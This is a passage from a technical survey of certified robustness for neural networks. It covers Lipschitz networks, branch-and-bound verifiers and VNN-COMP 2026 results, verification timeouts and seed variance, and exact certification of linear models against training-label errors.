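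Kaulen and colleagues certified more than half the CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius close to 0.008, or about 2 levels, using a convolutional network and training techniques designed for intervals. Deshmukh and colleagues certified none at 0.008, and also conclude that interval training fails on CIFAR-10. Their failure seems to result from their network and training setup rather than the dataset.

Adversarial examples add to the training time. On one Nvidia H100 processor, the search by Kaulen and colleagues took 96 hours for plain interval training and 237 hours for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, and 758 and 1,577 hours on Tiny ImageNet. These totals include a fast certification of each trained network, but they suggest that MTL-IBP takes at least twice as long to train as plain interval training. Memory use also rises, because the training algorithm has to store two limits for every neuron as well as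 its ordinary value, which makes about three times as many intermediate results.

Even so, a busy system soon saves more computation than the training added. Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures for 160 epochs means processing 8 million pictures. Each takes about as much computation as three forward passes, because the algorithm must also calculate how to adjust the weights, so training takes the equivalent of 24 million passes. If interval training doubles this, the extra 24 million passes match the computation needed to smooth 2,400 pictures with 10,000 copies each, or about 45,000 pictures with the betting method's 531 copies each. This calculation assumes networks of equal size and leaves out the loss of accuracy, which may cost the operator much more than the processors do.

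### A radius from the gap between two scores

A Lipschitz certificate uses one constant for the whole network instead of an interval for each neuron. Let s(x) be the list of scores that the network gives to the possible labels. Its Lipschitz constant is at most L, measured with the ℓ2 norm on both sides, if

‖s(x) − s(x′)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖₂ for all inputs x and x′.

Let M(x) be the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. According to the theorem that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, present, the label stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

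M(x) ÷ (√2 × L).

The factor √2 appears because an attacker can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. A change of length d in the input moves the list of scores by at most L × d. The most efficient attack divides this movement equally between the two scores, which narrows the gap between them by at most √2 × L × d. The ℓ∞ version has a factor of 2 instead, and L must then be measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

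Suppose L = 1, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the two highest scores are 0.62 for "car" and 0.28 for "truck". The gap is 0.34, so the certified radius is 0.34 ÷ 1.414 = 0.24, or 61 brightness levels. The picture is therefore certified at a radius of 36 levels but not at 72. If L were 10, the radius would be only 6 levels.

A large gap between the top two class scores is no evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a gap of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 was enough to close it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

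Once developers have computed L, each certificate takes only a subtraction and a division on top of the ordinary pass. The proof depends on the software never underestimating L, and some implementations have underestimated it.

### Building networks with a small constant

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network, but usually a very loose one. Seven layers with a constant of 2 each give L = 128, which would shrink the radius in the example from 61 levels to less than half a level. More accurate methods exist, but *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) points out that these methods often rely on semidefinite programs, a type of optimisation problem that becomes impractical for large networks.

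Most researchers therefore build every layer with a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. Orthogonal matrices suit this because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them. A penalty in the loss can make the weights orthogonal, but only approximately. A formula can convert freely chosen parameters into orthogonal weights at every training step. Finally, the training algorithm can move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

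When a formula produces the weights, developers can usually store the result after training, and the network then runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design. Exceptions include SOC layers, which repeat part of the calculation for every input, and layers that work with frequencies, which need a Fourier transform and its inverse each time.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not ensure useful certificates, because the gaps between scores may be tiny. The loss therefore has to reward a gap of at least √2 × L × ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the radius the developers want. More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite experiments on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, and others in which artificially generated images added up to 8 points.

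### Lipschitz networks on ImageNet

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest Lipschitz networks trained in this literature, with one and two billion parameters, and compares them with two earlier designs, LiResNet and BRONet. The table gives results on the full ImageNet dataset for an ℓ2 radius of 36 brightness levels, without generated images. Training times are for a machine with eight H100 processors.

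| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt can train a much larger network in similar time because it needs at most five extra matrix multiplications per update to keep its matrices orthogonal, and because it uses 16-bit numbers. LiResNet sometimes failed at that precision and needed 32 bits. BRONet uses complex numbers, and Hu and colleagues compare its memory and computing needs to those of 64-bit arithmetic. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which uses Lipschitz networks to label every pixel of a picture, also reports limited training overhead over unconstrained networks.

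Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters doubled the training time but added only 0.9 points of certified accuracy. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers exceed 85% accuracy, almost 30 points more than even the largest LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for a radius of 255 levels, which had an ordinary accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

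Smoothing reaches higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. At almost the same radius as in the table, the full vote in the tests by Zargarbashi and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 56.1%, and their 51-pass method, with its weaker guarantee, reached 48.5%. LipNeXt reaches 41.2% in one pass, with no chance of a sampling error. However, comparing the number of passes understates LipNeXt's relative computation, because its passes are much larger. The largest LipNeXt has about 80 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, a common network in ImageNet smoothing experiments with about 25 million. If computation grew in proportion to parameters, one pass of that LipNeXt would take more computation than 51 passes of ResNet-50.

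The low certified accuracy would also make a system abstain often if it answered only with a certificate. The largest LipNeXt labels 57.0% of pictures correctly, but only 41.2% are both correctly labelled and certified robust. The system would therefore abstain on at least 15.8% of pictures, and on 58.8% if it certified none of its mistakes.

The results are much better on CIFAR-10. A LipNeXt with 256 million parameters had an ordinary accuracy of 85.0% and a certified accuracy of 73.2% at 36 levels. Hu and colleagues raised these figures to 92.7% and 81.7% by doubling the number of parameters and adding generated pictures.

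### Which certifiers are fast enough for live use

Mangal and colleagues argued in 2023 that Lipschitz certifiers are ideally suited to live predictions. They thought smoothing, constraint solving, linear relaxations (the family that includes CROWN) and semidefinite programming needed too much computation. Lipschitz methods are not the only fast option, however. The same paper does not reject interval bounds, and elsewhere it mentions their speed. Interval bounds need two extra passes, which most systems that can run the network at all can handle. Smoothing has also become faster, and Voráček's betting method takes only a fraction of a second per CIFAR-10 picture.

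Accuracy is a better argument for Lipschitz methods. Comparing them fairly with interval training requires converting between norms, because interval training usually targets the ℓ∞ norm. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture move by 2 levels, the ℓ2 distance is 2 × √3,072, or about 111 levels, so an ℓ2 certificate for 111 levels covers every change that an ℓ∞ certificate for 2 levels allows. The LipNeXt with 512 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 55.8% at an ℓ2 distance of 108 levels, which is close enough for a rough comparison. Plain interval training reached a similar 53.2% with CROWN, but its ordinary accuracy was only 67.4%, compared with 92.7% for LipNeXt.

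Part of this advantage comes from LipNeXt's size and the generated pictures. Without those pictures, LipNeXt certified 43% to 46% at 108 levels, with ordinary accuracies of 82% to 85%. It certified less than plain interval training does, but was still much more accurate.

The comparison changes for larger ℓ∞ ranges. A range of 8 levels corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 443 levels, about four times the largest that Hu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. Plain interval training certified 33.6% of pictures at that range with CROWN. A Lipschitz network is therefore the better choice for covering small ℓ2 changes, while intervals look more promising when every pixel may change by several levels.

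### Limits on the choice of architecture

Lipschitz certificates exclude many of the designs that make modern networks accurate. Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies parts of the input by each other. Like x², whose slope 2x grows without limit, it has no single constant L that holds for all inputs. If the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, such a constant exists, but it may be far too large to give a useful radius.

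One of the replacements researchers have designed for attention uses the distance between two parts of the input instead of their product, but its Lipschitz bound gets worse as the input gets longer. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A certifier can pass interval bounds through attention by multiplying and dividing intervals, but each multiplication of related quantities makes the intervals wider than necessary.

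Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, are also a problem because they can raise a block's constant from 1 to 2. Thirty such blocks would give a limit of about one billion. Mangal and colleagues describe a design that avoids this by making the residual branch linear, which reduces what the block can represent. Newer residual layers keep the constant at 1 without that restriction.

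Even convolutions, the standard way for image networks to combine neighbouring pixels, are poorly suited to preserving distances. Hu and colleagues proved that, when pixels leaving one edge reappear at the opposite one, a convolution applied to one channel at a time preserves all distances only if it shifts the picture and possibly reverses its sign, with no other change. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

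Mangal and colleagues remain optimistic, partly because of a theorem that accurate and easily certified functions exist whenever differently labeled inputs are far enough apart. Training has not yet produced anything close to such a function on ImageNet. A company that already uses a transformer would have to replace it with a less accurate network to get Lipschitz certificates. With smoothing, it could keep the transformer but would use more computation for each prediction.

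## Benchmarks of verifying finished models before release

A release team can also keep its network unchanged and run a complete verifier, which may take several minutes per image. This usually works on small image classifiers, but the few images it leaves undecided can take up most of the computing time.

### How a complete verifier works

A complete verifier starts with fast linear bounds like those of CROWN. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each.

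Suppose a network has one input x, which an attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1, and two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5). The lead of "car" over "airplane" is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1.

When x is zero or less, both neurons output zero and the lead is 0.1. When x is positive, the first neuron's output is larger than the second's, so the lead is greater than 0.1. The label therefore never changes, but the verifier still has to prove this.

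Fixed intervals put the first neuron between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the lead could be as low as 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. Linear bounds do better because they take account of the fact that both neurons depend on x. The second neuron stays at zero until x reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 0.5 at x = 1. The straight line between its two end points, 0.25(x + 1), is never below it. The first neuron needs a line that is never above it, and any line kx with a slope k between 0 and 1 will do. The best choice is k = 0.25, which gives

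lead ≥ 0.25x − 0.25(x + 1) + 0.1 = −0.15.

This is still negative, so the verifier splits the problem at x = 0, where the first neuron switches on:

- If x is zero or less, both neurons are exactly zero and the lead is 0.1.
- If x is zero or more, the first neuron is exactly x. The second now starts from x = 0 instead of x = −1, so the line above it becomes 0.5x. The lead is at least x − 0.5x + 0.1, which is never below 0.1.

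The lead is positive in both cases, which completes the branch-and-bound proof.

One split was enough here, but any neuron whose input can be either positive or negative may need one, and each split can double the number of cases. Thirty such neurons can produce more than a billion cases. The verifier usually examines only a small fraction of them, because it drops a case as soon as its lower bound turns positive. Once it has fixed every such neuron in a case, the network is a linear formula there, and the verifier can calculate the lowest lead exactly. The search therefore always ends in a proof or a counterexample, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network.

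### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran 13 tools on Amazon's cloud, where each team chose one of three machine types of equal cost, two of which had a graphics card. Whoever proposed a benchmark set a time limit for each problem. The rules capped the total for each benchmark at six hours, although two are listed at 11.5 and 15 hours. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and the average limit was 141 seconds per problem.

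Tools gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong verdict. Speed did not affect the score, so the results show only how much each tool could solve within the limits. The table lists the five tools that solved the most problems, along with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one.

| Tool | Problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
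| alpha-beta-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 5.6 s |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 1.7 s |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 7.5 s |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 3.2 s |
| Bright | 2,048 (61%) | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2.9 s |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 3.6 s |

Alpha-beta-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card. "Alpha" refers to searching for the best lines, such as the one with a slope of 0.25 in the example, and "beta" to building the conditions of each split into the bounds. Vibecheck uses similar methods, but an AI wrote most of its code. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, and it came within 56 problems of the winner.

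SuperSimple attacks the network and then tries linear bounds, without splitting the problem into subproblems. It found 85% as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so most of the proofs in these benchmarks required more than simple bounds.

### What the competition results leave out

The winner's 94% does not mean that a team could certify 94% of its own test pictures, because counterexamples also count as solved problems. Almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved every problem in it. Some of the image benchmarks instead understate what a team could certify, such as the two based on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which leave out pictures that plain CROWN can certify.

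A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these allowed only a single pixel to change, so the verifier probably did not need to split most neurons into separate cases. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it settled 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each. The vision transformer benchmark used networks with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 of its 200 problems, for changes of one brightness level. Transformers in commercial use are thousands of times larger.

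Solving times were well suited to a release test but would usually be too long for a live system. In the first 60 or so CIFAR-100 problems, alpha-beta-CROWN typically needed about 1 second to find a counterexample and 19 seconds to complete a proof, though some proofs took only 2.5 seconds.

These times exclude starting the software, which took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds when the organisers measured it separately on trivially small networks. A permanently running service would avoid this delay by loading the software once. Starting alpha-beta-CROWN afresh for each of 10,000 test pictures would add 15.6 hours. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future competitions.

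### Timeouts on networks trained for certification

Challenging Certified Training, a new benchmark proposed by Konstantin Kaulen, comes with results for complete test sets. Kaulen trained six seven-layer networks with MTL-IBP, which combines an interval loss with an adversarial loss. He then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and range | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
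|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) |

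Of the 60,000 problems, 2,994 (5%) ran out of time. At 1,000 seconds each, the timeouts took about 832 hours, or almost 35 days on one machine. The wide CIFAR-10 network with a range of 2 levels accounts for 398 of those hours. The problems are independent, so 20 machines could run all the timeouts in less than two days. If a machine costs $2 an hour, the timeouts for all six networks would cost about $1,700. Most companies could afford that, but these networks are tiny by commercial standards.

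Timeouts can also distort comparisons between networks. At 2 levels, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy almost 6 points lower than the normal one. A misclassified picture is its own counterexample and needs no search, so the timeouts should all be on correctly labelled pictures. If so, the verifier found counterexamples for 1,092 correctly labelled pictures with the normal network and 1,076 with the wide one. The wide network may therefore be just as robust but harder to verify. Its true robust accuracy could be from 60.3% to 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the normal network.

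For the competition itself, Kaulen selected ten problems per network, three of which had timed out in his own run. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. Other tools did better than the winner on some pictures. Vibecheck took 4 seconds to find a counterexample that alpha-beta-CROWN missed, and NeuralSAT took 14 seconds for a proof that took alpha-beta-CROWN 69. Even SuperSimple took only 2 seconds to find a counterexample that took alpha-beta-CROWN 56.

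### Choosing a time limit

Most of the time spent on timeouts may be unnecessary when choosing between networks. Kaulen and colleagues looked for the networks with the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they selected the same networks after reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds. With a range of 2 levels, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These are six- to sevenfold reductions, although Kaulen and colleagues describe them as more than tenfold. On Tiny ImageNet, a limit of 250 seconds was needed to give the same selection.

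A shorter time limit can lower each network's certified accuracy, since a proof that takes 400 seconds would not count under a 100-second limit. A team could use 100 seconds while comparing candidates and use the longer limit only for the network it intends to release.

The share of queries that time out depends at least as much on the problem as on the time limit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses alpha-beta-CROWN to check whether part of a network behaves like the whole. In that paper, 1% of the CIFAR-10 queries timed out after 45 seconds, compared with 5% for TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft on the ground. A team therefore can't estimate its timeout rate from another team's, but a trial run on a few hundred images would give a reasonable estimate.

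### Correct answers withheld

In the same data, the normal CIFAR-10 network with a range of 2 levels labels 8,354 of the 10,000 pictures correctly, and the verifier certifies 6,604 of those. A system that answered only when it had a certificate would therefore withhold 1,750 correct answers, or 21% of the network's correct answers.

Of those 1,750 refusals, 1,092 would be justified because an attacker could change the label. The other 658 would result from the time limit.

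The system would also refuse some of the 1,646 pictures that the network gets wrong. The benchmark doesn't show how many, because it tests robustness only for the true label, and a wrong answer can also be robust. If the system refused all of them, it would refuse 34% of all pictures and answer the rest correctly. If it refused none of them, it would still refuse 17.5% of all pictures, and 20% of its answers would be wrong.

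All these figures assume that the system can wait up to 1,000 seconds. In the earlier comparison of similar networks, the fast certifier CROWN missed at least 13 points of certified accuracy. A loss of that size here would raise the number of correct answers withheld to about 3,050, more than a third of the total. Whether this is acceptable depends on the fallback. A person could check a third of the parts in a small workshop, but not a third of the pictures on a social network.

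### Trying cheap certifiers first

A cascade, which runs the cheapest certifier first, saves time only if that certifier succeeds often enough. If it takes time T₁ and certifies a share c of the pictures, and a second certifier takes T₂ for each of the rest, then

average time per picture = T₁ + (1 − c) × T₂.

The first stage saves time when T₁ is less than c × T₂. For example, a certifier that succeeds on 40% of pictures is worth trying first if it takes less than 40% as long as the next one.

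Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, using two small networks for handwritten digits, each with 500 hidden neurons. Each pixel could change by up to a tenth of the full brightness range. The faster certifier used linear programming, which optimises under linear constraints. The slower one used semidefinite programming, which gives tighter bounds but took 329 minutes per picture on a six-core processor.

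| Network | Certified by the cheap method | Certified by the expensive method | Certified by the cascade | Minutes per picture with the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a semidefinite method | 42% | 88% | 88% | 191 |
| Trained with a linear method | 82% | 88% | 88% | 59 |

The cascade saved 42% of the time on the first network and 82% on the second, the same shares that the fast certifier handled. It saved more when training had prepared the network for the fast certifier. Maleki and colleagues also split the slow certifier into steps, starting with few constraints and adding more only when needed, and skipped constraints that barely improved the bounds. These two changes reduced the times to 111 and 35 minutes.

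The paper's six cascade times were probably calculated from other results rather than measured separately. Each equals the share of pictures passed on to the slow certifier multiplied by that certifier's average time, with the fast certifier's time counted as zero. The pictures passed on could well take more or less time than average. The units are also in doubt, because another table gives times per picture in seconds that match the text only if they are minutes. Such an error would not affect the percentages, but the true times could be 60 times shorter.

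A cascade can certify more pictures than any of its members, since one proof from any sound certifier is enough. In one of the paper's examples, the looser certifier, which needs less compute, succeeded on 14% of pictures, the tighter one on 22%, and the cascade on 36%. In theory, the tighter certifier should have covered every picture the looser one did, but its solver sometimes failed to reach an answer.

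Attacks can serve as another quick first stage, because a sample with a known counterexample needs no further verification. Deshmukh and colleagues report that attacks removed 60 to 80% of their samples and made verification five times faster. If the attacks took no time, one would expect a fivefold gain from removing 80% of the samples, but only a 2.5-fold gain from removing 60%. A fivefold gain also requires a network on which most attacks succeed. On Kaulen's normal CIFAR-10 network with a range of 2 levels, only 13% to 21% of the correctly labelled pictures have a counterexample, depending on how the timeouts would have ended, so attacking first would remove few of them.

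Cascades do little to reduce timeouts, since a picture that none of the faster certifiers can certify still reaches the last stage and uses up the full time limit. They also lengthen the worst-case running time, because the hardest pictures go through every stage, which would be a drawback in a live system.

### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same design, training data and accuracy can still differ greatly in how many pictures a verifier can certify. The difference can come from the seed, a number that determines the random weights training starts from and usually the order in which the data is presented. Le and Cao (2026) measured this effect in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*.

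Le and Cao trained ten small four-layer networks with different seeds on MNIST's handwritten digits, and ten more to sort pictures of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost. They used ordinary training and stopped once a network reached 99.4% accuracy on the digits or 84% on the Mars pictures. They then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the same 100 test pictures for each network in a group, with a limit of five minutes per picture.

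| Dataset | Range (brightness from 0 to 1) | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the digit networks varied by only 0.06 points, but the share certified differed by as much as 83 points between the best and worst seeds.

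The size of the effect depends partly on the choice of ranges. On MNIST, the average share certified falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001, so a network that withstands only slightly larger changes than another can have a far higher score. A standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in range, or roughly 14% of 0.007. The networks probably differed much less in the size of the change they could withstand than in the percentage certified. But a company that has promised a fixed range would still have to report the percentage.

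The Mars results are less clear. With only 100 pictures, chance can move a percentage near 50% by about 5 points, which is close to the variation at most of the ranges tested. Only the variation at the largest range, 11.8 points, is well above that. The ranges are also extremely small, with even the largest being less than a quarter of one brightness level.

Le and Cao compare the variation with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gives confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, so they consider such results unconvincing. The criticism of missing intervals is fair, but their own networks had ordinary training, while many of those papers train specifically for certification, which might make the results more stable. Repeating the experiment with certified training would test this.

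### Recertifying after each retraining

Individual proofs no longer apply once a network's weights change, and the variation between seeds suggests that the old certified accuracy may not predict the new one well either. If the MNIST results at 0.007 are typical, the difference in certified accuracy between two training runs has a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points. A team that retrains such a network would have to run the verifier again, even if the accuracy and training data had hardly changed.

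Each retrained model has to be certified again before release. For the normal CIFAR-10 network with a range of 2 levels, the timeouts alone took 183 hours. That is longer than the 168 hours in a week, so a team that retrained weekly would need more than one machine.

The team could reduce the work by testing a random sample of 1,000 pictures instead of 10,000, which would cut the time spent on timeouts from 183 hours to about 18. At a certified accuracy of 66%, the sample's margin of error would be about 3 points, compared with 1 point for 10,000 pictures and 9 points for 100. A drop of 20 points would still be obvious, so the team could save the full test for networks that pass the smaller one.

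A team might also train several networks from different seeds and release the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test data. To check whether a lucky seed's advantage would carry over to other pictures, they split the 100 pictures into two halves and compared each network's results on them. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but between 0.31 and 0.83 on the Mars pictures, perhaps because results on 50 pictures are noisy. Choosing among seeds seems reasonable if the team selects the network on one set of pictures and reports its certified accuracy on another. Selecting among ten networks, however, takes ten times as much verification as testing one on the same pictures.

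## Checking whether errors in the training data could change a prediction

Retraining a model on every plausible version of its data is impractical even for small datasets. If up to 1% of 1,000 women may have wrongly received a negative label, there are more than 10^23 versions to try, as Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni point out in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021).

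For some simple models, a certifier can find the worst case without retraining the model. This works best for linear models and small decision trees, which cannot classify photographs well but are common in lending, hiring and other decisions based on tables of personal data.

### An exact answer for linear regression

Linear regression multiplies each feature of an input by a coefficient and adds up the results. The usual training method, least squares, has a formula for the coefficients θ:

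θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here X is the table of features, with one row per training record, and y is the list of labels, such as salaries. The prediction for a new input x is xᵀθ, which equals

z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights z depend only on the features, so an error in one label doesn't alter the effect of any other. The exact method that Meyer and colleagues published in 2022 relies on this:

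1. Calculate the weights z for the new input.
2. For each doubtful label, calculate how far the largest permitted correction could raise the prediction.
3. Add the k largest of these effects to the prediction, where k is the greatest number of labels that may be wrong.
4. Do the same in the other direction to find the lowest possible prediction.

If both extremes are within the tolerance, the method certifies the prediction. Otherwise, the altered labels are a counterexample, so the method is sound and complete.

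The paper's smallest example has two training labels, 3 and 4, with weights −1 and 2. The prediction is (−1 × 3) + (2 × 4) = 5. Suppose at most one label is wrong, by at most 1. Lowering the first label to 2 raises the prediction by 1, while raising the second to 5 raises it by 2. The highest possible prediction is therefore 7, and the lowest is 3. With a tolerance of 3, any prediction from 2 to 8 is acceptable, so the method certifies the prediction. With a tolerance of 1.5, it would return the altered second label as a counterexample.

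For yes-or-no decisions, the labels are 1 and −1, and the model answers "yes" when the sum is positive. The certifier checks whether the sum can change sign. It can also change labels in order of their effect until the answer reverses, which gives the smallest number of wrong labels that would reverse the decision.

A general-purpose optimisation solver can do the same check, but Meyer and colleagues found in 2023 that it took about 5 seconds per input, 80 to 200 times as long as their own method.

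The proof applies to a model fitted with the least-squares formula, including ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. It does not directly apply to a model trained by gradient descent, which approaches the solution in small steps, or to one trained on data reweighted to make the model fairer.

### How many predictions pass

The table gives the share of test inputs whose classification could not change, no matter which training labels were wrong. The Income task is to predict whether a person in Wisconsin earns more than $50,000. The mortgage data record whether lenders approved home loans. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. The digits are the ones and sevens from MNIST.

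| Dataset | 0.1% of labels wrong | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.3% | 93.1% | 84.4% | 60.8% | 13.1% |
| COMPAS | 96.2% | 85.2% | 72.8% | 46.6% | 6.7% |
| Mortgages | 93.9% | 79.4% | 61.3% | 33.7% | 0.4% |
| Income | 91.1% | 67.8% | 50.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% |

The Income model was trained on data from 26,153 people, so 1% of the labels is about 262. For almost half of the test inputs, changing the right 262 labels could reverse the prediction. Random typing errors would be much less likely to do so, because most of them would have small effects or cancel out. A failed certificate is therefore more worrying when the label errors are suspected to come from tampering or systematic discrimination than from careless data entry.

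Analysts can certify more predictions if they know where the errors are likely to be. With 12% of the labels in the Income dataset in doubt, no predictions could be certified. When the only doubtful labels were those of White people recorded as high earners, more than 60% of predictions could be certified.

A stronger penalty on large coefficients also increases the share of predictions that can be certified, but it lowers accuracy. In the 2022 experiments, a penalty that lowered accuracy by two points raised the share certified with 2% wrong labels from 60.8% to 94.1% on the digits and from 23.3% to 58.9% on Income. On COMPAS, the share rose from 46.6% to 61.1%.

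### One box for every input

The exact method repeats its search for each new input. The approximate method of Meyer and colleagues instead searches once for each coefficient, finding the highest and lowest values the coefficient could take given the permitted label errors. These ranges form a box that contains every model the company could have obtained. For a new input, the certifier only has to multiply the input's features by the ranges and add the results.

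This is quick, but the box also contains models that no permitted set of labels would produce. Suppose the prediction in the two-label example is the sum of the two coefficients. The first is y₁ + y₂ = 7 and the second is −2y₁ + y₂ = −2. If one label may be wrong by up to 1, the first coefficient lies between 6 and 8 and the second between −4 and 0. Adding these ranges gives a prediction between 2 and 8, but the true range is 3 to 7. A prediction of 8 would require the first label to be lower and the second higher, and only one label may be wrong.

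The 2022 paper reports these times for the Income data on a laptop:

| Inputs | Exact method | Approximate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 s | 4.8 s |
| 1,000 | 44.9 s | 6.3 s |
| 10,000 | 442.5 s | 22.0 s |

Straight lines through the last two rows give, for N inputs,

exact time ≈ 0.7 + 0.0442 N seconds,

approximate time ≈ 4.6 + 0.0017 N seconds.

The lines also match the times for 100 inputs to within about 0.1 seconds. They cross at about 90 inputs, above which the approximate method is faster.

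That number varies with the data and the test run. When Meyer and colleagues timed the methods again in 2023, the same calculation gave about 150 inputs on Income and 16 on the mortgage data. On COMPAS, the crossover in the 2022 timings is between 100 and 1,000 inputs.

The two timed runs also performed different tasks. The exact method changed labels until each prediction flipped, to find how many errors that prediction could withstand. The approximate method tested only one number of errors, 200, and certified no predictions. The exact method would probably take less time than reported here if it only had to check one fixed number of errors.

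In any case, 44 milliseconds per input is fast enough for most live decisions. The approximate method would save an operator about seven minutes per 10,000 inputs, and it loses many certificates:

| Dataset | Labels wrong | Certified by exact method | Certified by approximate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1% | 96.9% | about 90% |
| Income | 1% | 81.0% | just over 60% |
| Artificial data, 3 features | 10% | 79.1% | 60.2% |
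| Artificial data, 4 features | 10% | 76.4% | 45.5% |
| Artificial data, 5 features | 10% | 74.7% | 31.7% |

The digit and Income models had already lost two points of accuracy in exchange for robustness. The approximate method certified none of the most accurate digit model's predictions. Meyer and colleagues describe its losses on COMPAS as relatively small. On the artificial data, the losses grow with the number of features because each feature adds another range to the sum.

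The exact method therefore seems the better default for datasets of this size. The box is more useful for quickly surveying a large test set, or when the training set is large enough to make the exact search slow. If the exact search's running time grew in proportion to the number of training records, it would take about 17 seconds per input with 10 million records.

### Doubtful features as well as labels

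Errors in features are harder to handle because they change the weights z as well. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) treats each version of the dataset that could be correct as a "possible world", a term from database theory. The paper's system, Zorro, replaces each doubtful value with a symbol and carries the symbols through training.

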